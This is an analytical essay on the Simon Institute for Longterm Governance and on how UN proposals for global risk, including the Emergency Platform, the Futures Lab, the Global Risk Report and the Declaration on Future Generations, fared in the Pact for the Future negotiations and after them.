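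Applying for funding as an organisation made this worse. The founders did so because they needed institutional credibility to approach the UN, but funders found an organisation harder to assess than two individuals and feared it would be harder to close if it went wrong. As a compromise, EA Funds' infrastructure fund agreed to pay for a minimal version of the institute and reconsider after March 2022. In return, the institute agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until then. For part of its first year, it therefore could not seek larger grants that would have helped it build the record its funders wanted.

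The institute argued that the danger was small. People with experience of international policy had told it that its work was not particularly risky, and it found that the people who knew the UN least were the most worried. This is plausible, since UN officials hear from many groups with unusual ideas and forget most of them. But one would also expect insiders to say this about a colleague's project. The institute added that a lack of money increased the risk, because a team with no spare staff could not respond properly if something went wrong.

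Nuño Sempere, who had published short evaluations of several longtermist organisations in 2021, gave the most useful public criticism of the first-year review. He asked the founders if he could be blunt, and they happily agreed. He also found things to praise. He thought the evidence that the institute could be useful to both researchers and officials was fairly strong, and the case for working on *Our Common Agenda* even stronger. He wondered why the founders had put that case in the middle of a long post, and what their "mandate" involved.

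His more serious complaint was that he couldn't tell how the work was supposed to have an effect. He had once tried and failed to find out how governments chose the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and how much the goals then changed American aid spending. He suspected that the founders had an idea of how such things worked, and he wanted them to write it down, with numerical estimates of how much better $4 million would make *Our Common Agenda* and how much money the report would then influence. He offered a rough model of his own, which he said was probably wrong: the institute affected Guterres's agenda, the agenda affected the next set of development goals, and those goals affected foreign aid.

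Rich governments give roughly $200 billion a year in aid. If moving money to a better use makes it do 10 per cent more good, the institute would have to redirect $40 million, or 0.02 per cent of a single year's aid, to justify $4 million. A shift that small seems achievable, but nobody could detect it or trace it to a workshop in Geneva. It was reasonable to ask for an estimate of this kind because it would have exposed the founders' assumptions, but a funder could not have used it to tell whether those assumptions were true.

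Sempere also took the funders' decision as a sign that they did not yet trust the founders' judgement, and he doubted that the review would change this. He found the writing so formal and unfamiliar in style that he could not tell whether the founders were thinking clearly. He still concluded that a grant made sense as a gamble, reasoning that a funder can accept many failures in exchange for an occasional large success.

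The founders thanked him and said they had meant to reply in depth, but that it was never the best use of their time. By then they had secured around two years of funding. They pointed him to their blog, but conceded that because they wrote it for a UN audience, he might "understandably remain on the fence".

When Sempere later reread his comment, he did not think it exactly wrong, but he felt that he had shown too little respect for the difficulty of running an organisation and had set a standard that was "in some sense inhuman". He would now give such feedback in private. His second thoughts were generous, and they concerned his manner more than his argument. But if critics make these points only in private, donors lose one of the few independent assessments they have of a group that works mostly out of public view.

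The institute had promised to answer at least part of his question. It said it would publish a more systematic assessment of its impact in the third quarter of 2022. After the Summit of the Future, it planned to publish an evaluation of its UN work and reconsider its plans.

### The disaster-reduction office

The clearest example of the institute's method is its relationship with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, a Geneva body that helps governments prepare for disasters. The office's main task is to support the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement that governments reached in Japan in 2015 and that runs until 2030.

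The Sendai Framework was, in principle, an obvious place to raise catastrophic risk. It already covers biological and technological hazards as well as earthquakes and floods, so nobody had to persuade governments to widen it. Its midterm review, in 2022 and 2023, also gave outsiders a chance to contribute.

The Framework's targets give disaster agencies little reason to spend money on the risks that most concern longtermists. One of its main targets is to lower the average death rate from disasters in 2020 to 2030, compared with 2005 to 2015. Stronger flood defences can reduce that rate, but preventing an engineered pandemic would not show up in the comparison, because neither decade's average would include the deaths prevented.

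The connection began with the Cambridge workshops of 2021, after which the disaster office said it wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. The Swiss government also invited Stauffer to be a youth delegate on disaster reduction. During the review, the institute spoke at the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction, the UN's main conference on the subject, and at the high-level meeting of governments that concluded the process, according to Digital Watch's profile *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, which closely follows the institute's own description of itself. It used these occasions to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, among other things.

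The office also commissioned the institute to write a study for the review, *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change*, which set out 30 strategies. The study explains the main risks of AI systems and how governments might manage them. Digital Watch calls it the first UN report on its subject. Ord's 2020 essay was only one contribution to a UN report about something else, whereas this was a whole study under a UN office's name. A diplomat who wants to raise the subject can cite it without seeming eccentric. It is still the work of outside authors, and no government had to approve it.

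In 2023 the institute and the office wrote a briefing note on "hazards with escalation potential", meaning hazards that could grow into global catastrophes. The phrase put the institute's concerns in terms familiar to disaster officials, who work from lists of hazards. They could consider which of these might escalate without having to accept a philosophical argument about humanity's long-term potential, and they would still arrive at many of the same dangers. The note also suggested that AI might soon become a main driver of several other hazards. On this view AI matters mainly because it makes hazards already on the list worse, for instance by helping an attacker to design a pathogen or disable a power grid.

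A contact made at a workshop led to a commissioned study and a joint publication within about two years. The institute probably deserves most of the credit for these documents. Without it, the office might have commissioned something on technological risk from another group, but would have been less likely to put "existential risk" in the title.

An effect on what the office does is much harder to find. Digital Watch credits the institute with the two publications and the speeches, but mentions no new programme, budget line or change to the office's list of hazards. Its profile draws closely on the institute's own account, so it would be a natural place to mention one. The office published its list of 302 hazards with the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, in 2020, the year before the institute existed. The list already had categories for biological,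 technological and societal hazards, so their inclusion was not the institute's doing.

On the five-part test, the study and the note contributed a little independent information. They could not create a mandate, since governments did not adopt them, and they brought the office no staff or authority to act. The office depends mostly on voluntary contributions, so even officials convinced by the study would have needed a donor to start a programme. If a government changed its national risk assessment and cited either document as a reason, that would be evidence of use.

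### From every risk to one

In its early years the institute avoided specializing in AI. It said in 2022 that working on risk in general suited the way diplomats talked and protected it from looking partisan. According to Digital Watch, the institute narrowed its focus to AI governance in 2023.

The institute attributes the change partly to what it heard from others. In January 2023 it held a workshop where academics, officials and campaigners discussed how to prepare the UN for future technologies, including AI and biotechnology. The institute's submission to the negotiations on the Compact, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, says that three such workshops over six months identified AI governance as an important subject to recommend. After reading other groups' submissions and consulting more widely, the institute settled on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI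 systems that companies adapt to many tasks.

Other explanations are compatible with this one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and diplomats who had never asked about AI suddenly wanted someone to explain it. In the same month, the institute's largest known donor collapsed. Open Philanthropy, which became the institute's largest source of money, paid from a programme on AI risk. The founders had always counted AI among the most serious dangers, so funding is unlikely to explain that belief, but a general programme on catastrophic risk would probably have been harder to fund.

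Specialising in AI had drawbacks. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war were no less dangerous than before, and the institute had spent two years building contacts among people who deal with biological weapons and natural disasters. Its input to the Declaration on Future Generations was part of the older, broader programme. But a team of this size could not follow every subject at the Summit, and AI was the one governments most obviously lacked knowledge about.

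The institute's later work looks quite different from its 2021 plan. It followed the Compact negotiations through 2024 and responded to successive drafts. In 2025 it made recommendations on how governments should design the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue, published a report on their structure, and ran workshops to support the diplomats negotiating them. Its fundraising page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, now lists developing policy recommendations among its main activities, although the institute had once declined to recommend anything on its own.

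The change was probably an improvement. The original rule made sense when the founders had little standing and longtermists had few concrete proposals. But once governments had promised a panel, somebody had to suggest how many experts it should have and who should choose them, and a group that only facilitated would have left those questions to others.

The institute still uses its older method in its teaching. Digital Watch lists a three-part series of AI briefings for countries' permanent delegations, or missions, to the UN in Geneva, and courses in English and French for those in New York. The institute also gave live demonstrations of what AI systems could do, and talks on narrower topics such as controlling computing power and sharing AI's benefits between countries. The EA Forum's more recent entry on the institute also lists educating diplomats and civil servants as one of its main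 activities.

These courses may well be the most valuable thing the Simon Institute does. A small country's mission may have one diplomat covering AI along with several other subjects, and nobody at home who can explain a technical paper before the next morning's session. Large countries can ask their own ministries, and companies are happy to brief anyone. A free course from a non-profit could therefore improve the negotiation even if it didn't change the text.

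But it is awkward for the institute to teach diplomats about a negotiation while also recommending its outcome. Its main donors want governments to take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously, while many of the countries that most need its courses care more about access to the technology. The institute teaches both sides, and it says that AI could speed up development and help with climate change. It also supports individual policy actors privately, and nobody outside those conversations can assess that support.

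## What became of the proposals for managing global shocks?

Four proposals in *Our Common Agenda* were meant to help the UN foresee and respond to disasters: the Emergency Platform, the Futures Lab, the Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, and the repurposed Trusteeship Council. Guterres could start the Lab and publish the report on his own authority, and he did both in a modest form. Setting up the Platform and repurposing the Council needed governments' agreement. Governments reduced the Platform proposal to a request that he consider the subject, and none of the 56 actions in the Pact for the Future is about the Council.

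The proposals failed despite having well-connected supporters. Guterres appointed an advisory board under two former leaders, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, to make his ideas more concrete, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *The road to the UN's Summit of the Future* (2024). The board published its report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, in 2023. The foundation, a Swedish charity that works on global catastrophic risk, also supported Guterres's office directly and listed the Emergency Platform among its priorities.

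Effective altruists' ideas were circulating in the UN's own research institutions by then. Seven months before the Summit, in a paper for the UN University called *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'*, Day (2024) quoted Ord's estimate that there is a one in six chance of a catastrophe ending humanity within a century. He also pointed readers to a critique of that estimate and cited the Simon Institute's note on hazards with escalation potential for its finding that the UN was poorly prepared. In two years of consultations, he had often heard people call for an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for existential risks. But he thought most of the boldest proposals were still "mired in academic centres, not on the desks of today's leaders".

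### The Emergency Platform on paper

Guterres set out his design in a policy brief for governments, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (March 2023). He defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's people and has secondary effects in several sectors. He counted at least two this century, COVID-19 and the 2022 surge in living costs. He said future shocks might include another pandemic, the release of a biological agent, an attack on digital networks, a break in the flow of goods or money, or a major event in outer space, and he left room for unforeseen risks. He didn't list AI, though an AI disaster could fit several of these categories.

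The Platform would be a set of procedures with no permanent staff. When a crisis began, the Secretary-General would consult the President of the General Assembly, the affected countries, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the President of the Security Council. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it. If he activated the Platform, agencies would lend him experts from a list drawn up in advance, and existing budgets would cover the first costs. Governments, companies and others taking part would make specific commitments and accept responsibility for keeping them. The Platform would close after a fixed period unless he extended it.

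In 2021, Guterres wanted a large enough crisis to trigger the Platform automatically. In 2023 he still asked for a "standing authority" to convene it "automatically", but his procedure set no thresholds and left the decision to the Secretary-General. "Automatically" now meant that the Secretary-General could convene the Platform without going back to governments for permission each time. On the five-part test, this would have been a small gain in authority to act.

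Standing authority would have added little because the Secretary-General could already bring people together. In April 2022 he had convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. Standing authority would mainly have let the UN prepare in advance. It would also have supported a more ambitious request, that UN agencies and international financial institutions such as the World Bank "cooperate with and report to the Secretary-General" during a shock. Those organizations would still have answered to their own governing bodies, so it is unclear what he could have done if one refused.

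### What governments accepted

Action 54 of the Pact covers managing global shocks. The text the UN General Assembly adopted differs from the 2023 proposal on almost every point that would have changed who had the authority to do what.

| Point | Guterres's proposal, March 2023 | Action 54, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Emergency Platform | No mention of a platform |
| Power | A standing authority to convene | A request to "consider approaches", "within existing authorities" |
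| Governments' part | The Secretary-General consults, then decides | The approaches themselves require consultation, and national "ownership and consent" is a guiding principle |
| Agencies and banks | Cooperate with and report to the Secretary-General | Keep their existing mandates, with no duplication |
| War | No special rule | An armed conflict is not a complex global shock "by itself", but its effects could be |
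| Promises made in a crisis | Participants accept accountability | No mention |

Guterres reported that governments liked the idea in early discussions but asked what would activate the Platform, who would belong to it and who would pay for it. They also warned against duplicating the work of other bodies. Governments negotiated the final wording in private, so it is better evidence of what the objections were than of who raised them.

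Governments seem to have feared losing sovereignty most. A government with a disease outbreak or a financial collapse on its territory might find that the Secretary-General had declared a global emergency and invited banks, companies and campaigners to discuss what it should do. Guterres had tried to prevent this objection by promising full respect for sovereignty and stating that each country had primary responsibility for people on its territory. Governments still put the principle of consent into Action 54, and they also removed the proposed power to declare an emergency, which had made that principle necessary.

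The other fear was about the Secretary-General's influence, since whoever decides that an event is a global shock also has some influence over who gets blamed for it. The 2022 crisis in food and energy prices followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a government at war would have had reason to want the sentence on armed conflict. The Stimson Center (2024), an American think tank, noted that recent shocks had led to calls for the UN to coordinate more aid, while others were demanding that it correct injustices in its own structure. Countries that already thought the UN served the powerful were probably reluctant to give it more discretion in an emergency.

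Governments did promise to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening them during crises. This matters a little, because it confirms in an agreed text that he may do what he did in 2022. But they did not grant the new power he had asked for, and they gave him further work to do.

### How the Pact was adopted

Germany and Namibia led the negotiations on the Pact, which took about 18 months. In the last weeks they tried several times to close the text through a silence procedure, but each time at least one government objected. Senior officials then stepped in to break the deadlock, according to Bellion-Jourdan's *The United Nations’ Pact for the Future*. Some passages got weaker during the negotiations, but the one on Security Council reform got stronger. The zero draft contained only a placeholder, whereas the adopted text promises to intensify talks on the future of the veto.

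The President of the General Assembly released the final drafts on the eve of the Summit, and nobody was sure what Russia would do. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that Guterres arrived with three speeches, one each for approval, rejection and an unclear result.

Russia's amendment would have barred the UN and its agencies from interfering in countries' internal affairs. Global Policy Forum (2024) quotes Russia's complaint that there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations" and that the coordinators had behaved like autocrats. The UN Charter already contained the principle, so the amendment would have changed little in law, but it would have given governments another provision to cite against attempts to act on the Pact.

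The Assembly set the amendment aside by voting 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, for the African Group's motion to take no action on it. Mexico seconded the motion, objecting that Russia had never raised the amendment during the negotiations, according to the United Nations' official record, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. Mexico had wanted changes of its own but had given them up. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria joined Russia in voting against the motion. China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to the Armenian news site 1lurer (2024).

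Governments voted only on whether to consider the amendment, although some accounts describe this as a vote on the amendment itself or even on the Pact. The vote is therefore a poor measure of enthusiasm for the Pact. Some of the 143 may have disliked parts of the text but wanted the argument to end, and 28 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Still, the African Group led the opposition to the amendment, even though Russia had claimed to be protecting poorer countries from Western pressure.

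Governments adopted the Pact without settling how to pay for it. The Secretariat told them that Guterres would submit requests for resources in 2025 and later years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

### What follows from "existential risks"

In the Pact's second paragraph, governments state that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them the result of human choices. This was a success for people who had spent three years trying to get the idea into UN texts, because the sentence uses their term and diplomats can now quote it as agreed language.

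The sentence on existential risk creates no direct commitment. Governments did not define the two kinds of risk in it, list them or ask anybody to monitor them, and the next sentence turns to the suffering of people alive today. Governments may not all have meant what longtermists mean, either. Mwangi and colleagues record that Samoa, speaking for small island states, called climate change an existential threat, and that Haiti used "existential" for trafficking, hurricanes and droughts. A country that expects to lose its land to the sea can support a sentence on existential risk without thinking of human extinction.

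The commitments closest to addressing existential risk are elsewhere in the Pact. In the chapter on peace, governments warn that a nuclear war could threaten humanity's existence, and they repeat their promises on disarmament. The Global Digital Compact covers AI, and Action 54 covers shocks of every kind. These could all reduce existential risk, but governments would probably have addressed nuclear weapons and AI without the sentence in the Pact's second paragraph.

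### Hormuz

The UN at least began the preparatory work. *Action 54(a)*, a page on its public tracker, lists two completed steps. Guterres's office set up an internal task team, due by April 2025, and prepared a short paper, due by June, with definitions and a map of existing crisis mechanisms. The office planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. Guterres also promised to finish standard procedures for global shocks by December 2025, but the page lists no finished procedures.

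Soon afterwards, in March 2026, tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by more than 90 per cent during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, according to figures from the UN's food agency (UN News, 2026). The UN's aid coordinators called the crisis the worst disruption to humanitarian supply chains since COVID-19 and the start of the war in Ukraine. Guterres's 2023 list of shocks had included a break in the global flow of goods. Under Action 54 the war itself would not count as a complex global shock, but its effects on food, energy and fertiliser probably would.

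Guterres responded by appointing an envoy and creating a task force. Reuters (2026) reported on 27 March that Jorge Moreira da Silva, the head of the UN's project services office, would lead the task force and design a mechanism to keep trade moving through the strait. In the United Nations statement on the plan, Guterres promised to consult the countries concerned and to operate the mechanism "with full respect for national sovereignty". It is unclear whether the task force used the procedures, definitions or contacts from the work on Action 54.

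This case supports both sides of the argument about the Platform. Guterres evidently didn't need a standing authority to act, but he convened the 2022 group about two months after Russia's invasion and announced the Hormuz task force at least two weeks into the war. That may be fast enough for a food crisis that builds over a season. In a pandemic or cyberattack, the first two weeks could matter more than the following six months, and a list of experts with agreements already signed would be useful.

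A Platform could not have reopened the strait, however. Even the most ambitious version of Guterres' proposal would only have convened the right people sooner, without giving them power over any navy. By August, shipping was still disrupted and hunger was getting worse, according to UN News' *Global food supply has become ‘collateral damage’ in conflicts* (2026). Guterres could only insist that the warring parties stop using sea routes as "instruments of coercion".

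### The Lab and the Council

The Futures Lab survived because Guterres did not have to ask governments for it. In his 2023 brief, he said he had already committed to the lab and the risk report, but he asked governments to "decide" on the Emergency Platform. Day notes that by February 2024 he had formed a UN Futures Lab Network to expand the organisation's foresight work.

A network probably costs less than the Lab that Guterres proposed in 2021, because its members can also do other jobs. None of the Pact's 56 actions is about the Lab, though governments do call for better foresight in the attached Declaration on Future Generations. That gives the network some indirect support, but it doesn't create posts, guarantee a budget or require anyone to respond to the network's warnings.

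The Trusteeship Council, by contrast, already exists as one of the UN's main organs, but giving it a new job raised the old fear of having to amend the Charter. Day still listed the idea in early 2024, but grouped it with proposals for a world government, a phrase he thought no serious politician would dare to use. He also mentioned a rival suggestion for a "Global Resilience Council". Governments that would not accept a set of emergency procedures were unlikely to accept a new intergovernmental council for future generations and global risk. The Trusteeship Council still does not have the role that Guterres proposed for it.

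### The first global risk report

Guterres had promised an assessment of major risks every five years. The UN based the first on an opinion survey run with a risk institute at the National University of Singapore. According to the UN's account, the researchers reviewed more than 40 risk reports, listed over 100 risks from them and reduced the list to 28. They defined a global risk as an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". The definition covers slow decline as well as sudden disaster, and it does not separate extinction risks from lesser ones.

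More than 1,100 people from government, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries answered the survey. The questions covered how important each risk was, how the risks interacted and how well international institutions could manage them. The survey report called the risks that respondents thought important but the world was not ready for "global vulnerabilities". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that there were eleven.

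AI's position depends on which part of the results one reads. IISD's headline named AI and frontier technologies as top risks for 2025 to 2031. The *UN Global Risk Report* gives most prominence in its key findings to false and misleading information, and Dawn reported that environmental risks dominated the list. All three descriptions can be true, since a risk can score highly on one question and lower on another. AI has clearly moved up since 2021, when Guterres did not name it among the major risks.

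A survey like this measures what informed people worry about, which is different from what is likely to happen. Day warned in 2024 that people judge risks by their own experience, and so underestimate disasters that have never occurred. Nobody has experienced an engineered pandemic or lost control of a powerful AI system, so the 1,100 people surveyed would tend to underestimate both risks. The survey is still useful because it shows where officials and experts think institutions are weakest, but the Lab in the 2021 plan would probably have produced better independent information.

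The report also came too late for the negotiators to use. The UN had planned to launch it before the Summit and kept 2024 in the title, but published it on 3 July 2025, more than nine months after governments adopted the Pact. The clearest use of it so far is by The Independent Panel, a group of pandemic experts. In the Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, co-chair Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, cited the findings to urge leaders to act on biological risks. She was already campaigning for this, so the report gave her another argument but probably didn't change what she did. Guterres promised a second edition by December 2026.

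### Doing more with fewer people

Meanwhile, the UN was running out of cash. At the end of 2025 members owed it $1.6 billion, equal to 46 per cent of its regular budget for 2026. By October 2026 it had cut more than 3,000 regular-budget posts. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) calls the shortage an "extreme liquidity crisis" and describes the UN80 Initiative as Guterres's response to it. UN80, named after the organisation's 80th anniversary in 2025, is a programme to cut costs, review old mandates and reorganise the UN's bodies.

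UN officials present UN80 as a way to carry out the Pact. At a General Assembly stocktake in July 2026, Guterres's deputy, Amina Mohammed, called it the "operational vehicle" for the Pact and the development goals, and many delegations agreed that UN80 and the Pact were complementary, according to IISD. An organisation with fewer overlapping agencies might indeed respond to a crisis more coherently, but the achievements Mohammed listed concerned development lending, debt, credit ratings and alternatives to GDP. She mentioned Hormuz as a problem and did not cite it as a case where the Pact had helped.

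It is unclear how many of the lost posts belonged to people who worked on foresight or risk. The surviving instruments are vulnerable to cuts, though, because each depends on effort from other bodies. Guterres designed the Emergency Platform to run on seconded experts, and an agency that has just dismissed staff will be slower to lend those who remain. A mandate review also tends to favour work that governments have explicitly ordered. Action 54 gives officials a little protection because somebody has to report on it, but the Futures Lab has much less.

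| Instrument | Mandate | Money and staff | Independent information | Authority to act | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Platform, now Action 54 | Weak: a request to consider approaches | An internal task team | None of its own | Nothing beyond the Secretary-General's existing role | Unclear whether it helped in the Hormuz crisis |
| Futures Lab | Indirect, through the Declaration's support for foresight | A network; no guaranteed budget | Possible, but modest | None | No known decision based on its work |
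| Global Risk Report | Guterres's own initiative | University partner for the first survey | Some: opinions from 136 countries | None | A pandemic panel cited it |
| Trusteeship Council | No new role | None for this purpose | None | None | None |

### Superficial, or a start?

Critics had predicted something like this within days of the Summit. *With climate change now at our doors* (2024), a Club of Rome opinion article first published by Reuters, called the commitments "superficial". It said governments had set few concrete targets, relied on existing frameworks and offered too little money. It quoted the Pact's acknowledgement of existential risks and argued that the rest of the text did not live up to it. Its main concern was the climate and the natural systems that keep it stable, but it also listed nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI, and wrote of trillions of future people, as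 longtermists do. It did not blame Guterres, saying that governments had limited what he could do. Kauffmann's *Is the future trapped in today's uncertainties?* (2024) similarly found that most of the 56 actions were aspirations with few tools for carrying them out. Kauffmann also explained that the text was so broad because every group had fought for a mention of its own subject, since an omission would have looked like a rejection.

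The reply is that a broad commitment gives people something to build on. In the United Nations University's *What could the Pact for the Future mean for Geneva?*, Day and a colleague argued that the action on global shocks was "necessarily an open-ended commitment", since nobody knows what the next shock will be. They proposed two new offices in Geneva to help put the Pact into practice, and conceded that sceptics might be right about the shortage of money. Bellion-Jourdan likewise thought the Pact's ambition would depend on its implementation. He cited Brazil's president, who had recalled that an earlier round of UN reform produced the Human Rights Council while other ideas came to nothing.

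Uncertainty about the next shock is a good reason not to specify the response in detail, but it doesn't justify leaving open who may convene one, which was the question Guterres had asked. Governments did better on AI, turning two promises in the Compact into working bodies within two years. Those promises named the bodies to be created, while Action 54 calls only for approaches to be considered. This difference in wording probably explains part of the difference in results.

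Heads of state and government will review the whole Pact in 2028. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends before then, in December 2026. His successor will inherit Action 54 but will be free to drop the Futures Lab and the risk report, which Guterres started.

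## What does the Declaration on Future Generations require, and has anyone acted on it?

Governments acknowledge "catastrophic and existential risks" in the second paragraph of the Pact for the Future, but neither term appears in the Declaration on Future Generations attached to it. The omission is strange, since future generations will exist only if humanity survives. The Declaration also falls well short of what Toby Ord and three colleagues asked for in January 2023.

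Most of the promises in the Declaration are too general to check, but two are specific. Governments will hold a General Assembly meeting on future generations during the session that begins in September 2028, and the Secretary-General must write a progress report for it. Guterres wanted to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but governments declined to pay for the post, and he has not filled it.

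### What the advocates asked for

In their January 2023 brief, Hale and colleagues wanted the Declaration to be a short text modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has fewer than 1,800 words. They warned that drafters would come under pressure to add "parochial interests and pet issues". To keep these out, they suggested that an issue should qualify only if today's choices about it have effects that last far into the future, matter a great deal to the people living then, and are within humanity's collective control. They thought four subjects met these criteria: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development.

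Existential risk was the clearest case for them, because it determines whether later generations live at all. They wanted governments to take even unlikely risks seriously, just as drivers wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly be safe. They were particularly concerned about advanced biotechnology and AI systems "not aligned with human values". They also wanted experts to assess new technologies as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate science.

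They also had ambitious ideas about institutions. They preferred a High Commissioner for Future Generations to an envoy, because a commissioner would be more independent and have a proper office. The UN has only two High Commissioners, for human rights and for refugees. The proposed commissioner would report on major risks and review important UN decisions for their effects on future people. Governments would also have a permanent forum for comparing their policies, and would reaffirm the Declaration's principles every 25 years.

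That September, Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues (2023) made a more modest case in *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations*, a memo to the ministers about to meet in New York to prepare the Summit. Contributors included Malou Estier of the Simon Institute and people from the UN Foundation, the International Chamber of Commerce and a partnership for future generations in Africa. The group asked ministers to insist on a clear definition of future generations and to support a "voice" and a forum for them at the UN. They did not mention existential risk, and they described meeting the 2030 development goals as the most important step governments could take for future generations.

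Villalobos, Hale, Estier and six others also endorsed a joint submission for the Pact's zero draft. They proposed an Envoy, a forum, a report on future generations every five years, and regular reviews of each government's performance. For individual countries, they suggested ombudspersons, reserved seats in parliament, and laws making it easier to sue a government on behalf of people not yet born. They did not mention existential risk either, and they mentioned risks from emerging technologies once, in a passage on preparing for crises.

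The advocates had therefore dropped their most distinctive request, a mention of existential risk, from their joint proposals before governments had a draft of the Declaration to edit. They may have had good reasons, since an alliance that included business and youth groups could agree on an envoy more easily than on human extinction, and the Simon Institute had already found that the subject put officials off. Ord or the institute may also have raised it privately. But the coalition didn't ask for it at the zero-draft stage, which was its best opportunity.

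The coalition also had plenty of competition. The United Nations' *Compilation of Stakeholders' written inputs for the Declaration on Future Generations* lists well over a hundred contributors, from Amnesty International to the Guides and Scouts of Finland. It includes an Oxford project that took part in the joint submission, but it does not list the Simon Institute under its own name.

### From the zero draft to the final text

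The ambassadors of Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations as co-facilitators. They circulated the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* in March 2024 and revised it three times before governments adopted the *Declaration on Future Generations* that September.

| Point | Advocates' request | Zero draft | Revisions | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | All people not yet born, as distinct from today's youth | Generations that "do not yet exist, are yet to come" and will "eventually inherit this planet" | Shortened in the first | "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet" |
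| Catastrophic or existential risk | A main theme in January 2023, missing from the later joint proposals | Neither term; better preparation for "future global shocks" | "Crises" added in the second, "challenges" in the third | Neither term; "future global shocks, crises and challenges" |
| Emerging technology | Careful stewardship, with AI and biotechnology as particular concerns | "Safe, secure and trustworthy technology" | "Ethical" added in the first; "safe" and "secure" gone by the third | "Responsible and ethical use"; no mention of AI |
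| Special Envoy | A High Commissioner, and later an Envoy | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | "Encourage", then "request", then "take note" | "Take note" of his proposal |
| Follow-up | A permanent forum, with regular reports and reviews | Options for an annual forum or meeting, a review every five years, a place on the Assembly's agenda and an annual report | Options kept in the first and made less frequent in the second; one meeting and one report in the third | One meeting and one report, in the session starting in September 2028 |

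The advocates had the most success with the definition of future generations. The adopted wording is very close to that of the Maastricht Principles, a 2023 statement on future generations' human rights that both the September memo and the joint submission quoted. The advocates may have brought this wording to the drafters' attention, but others could have done so too, and Guterres had already separated young people from future generations in *Our Common Agenda*.

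The best textual evidence of the January brief's influence is a clause that governments later removed. Hale and colleagues had proposed a "dynamic compact" between present and future generations, which governments would regularly review and reaffirm. The zero draft contained the same idea in similar words. One option was a forum that would "reaffirm and update" the duties of present generations, creating "a living compact between past, present, and future". The second revision dropped the "living compact" and limited the meeting to reviewing how governments were carrying out the Declaration. The third revision provided for only a single meeting.

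Successive drafts strengthened and then weakened the wording on the Envoy. In the United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, governments would "request" the Secretary-General to make the appointment, which would have given him a clear mandate. In the *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*, they only "take note" of his proposal, which is neutral wording. The drafts do not show which governments objected.

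The third revision also contained a promise to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons". This was the only reference in any of the five versions to a specific technology that could plausibly threaten human survival, and governments cut it from the final text. They may have seen no need to repeat themselves, since they discuss nuclear war in the Pact and AI in the Global Digital Compact. But they repeat themselves elsewhere in the Declaration, which makes this explanation less convincing.

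The wording on rights also changed, which affects how much legal use anyone can make of the text. In the zero draft, governments would guarantee the "rights of future generations to thrive". In the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, "rights" became "ability", and later "opportunity". A similar phrase about their right to health lasted until the second revision. In the adopted version, governments refer instead to the "needs and interests" of future generations.

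Governments usually have more discretion over how to treat an interest than a right. Hale and colleagues cite Germany, whose constitution refers to the state's responsibility towards future generations. In 2021 its highest court relied on that clause to require stronger climate policy. The judges reasoned that one generation may not use up most of the country's carbon budget and leave the next with drastic cuts and a severe loss of freedom. The Declaration isn't legally binding, so it could not have had this effect directly, but a clear statement of rights would have given lawyers more to quote.

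Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reported after the Summit that governments had acknowledged the rights of future generations and recommended an envoy. Both were in earlier drafts but not in the text that governments adopted.

### Thirty-two paragraphs of promises

The Declaration has ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. It is far less focused than the model that Hale and colleagues had in mind, though not much longer. The principles cover peace, human rights, development, solidarity between generations, the environment, technology, gender equality, disability, racism and the UN itself. In the commitments, governments promise physical education, better routes for legal migration and cooperation on returning museum pieces to their countries of origin. Many of these things would benefit people not yet born,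 as good policies usually do, but few would pass the test that Hale and colleagues proposed for keeping the text short.

In 2028, it would be very difficult for an outsider to show that a particular government had broken most of these commitments. Governments "pledge to" promote stability, honour cultural diversity and strengthen cooperation, with no starting point or target. Their promise to eliminate "all forms of persistent historical and structural inequalities" is instead so demanding that every country will fall short and none will look worse than the rest.

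The actions are more practical. Governments undertake to "implement, institutionalize and monitor" their commitments by using foresight, assessing the future effects of policies, analysing risks better and coordinating their ministries. An outsider could at least check whether a country assesses new laws for their effects on future generations. But the Declaration sets no deadline or minimum standard, and it does not require governments to report on what they have done. From the second revision onwards, the text offered UN help with this work only to countries that asked for it.

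The exception is the last paragraph, in which governments "decide" to convene the review meeting and "request" a report from the Secretary-General. Both give identifiable people work to do within a fixed period, but neither obliges a government to change its domestic policy.

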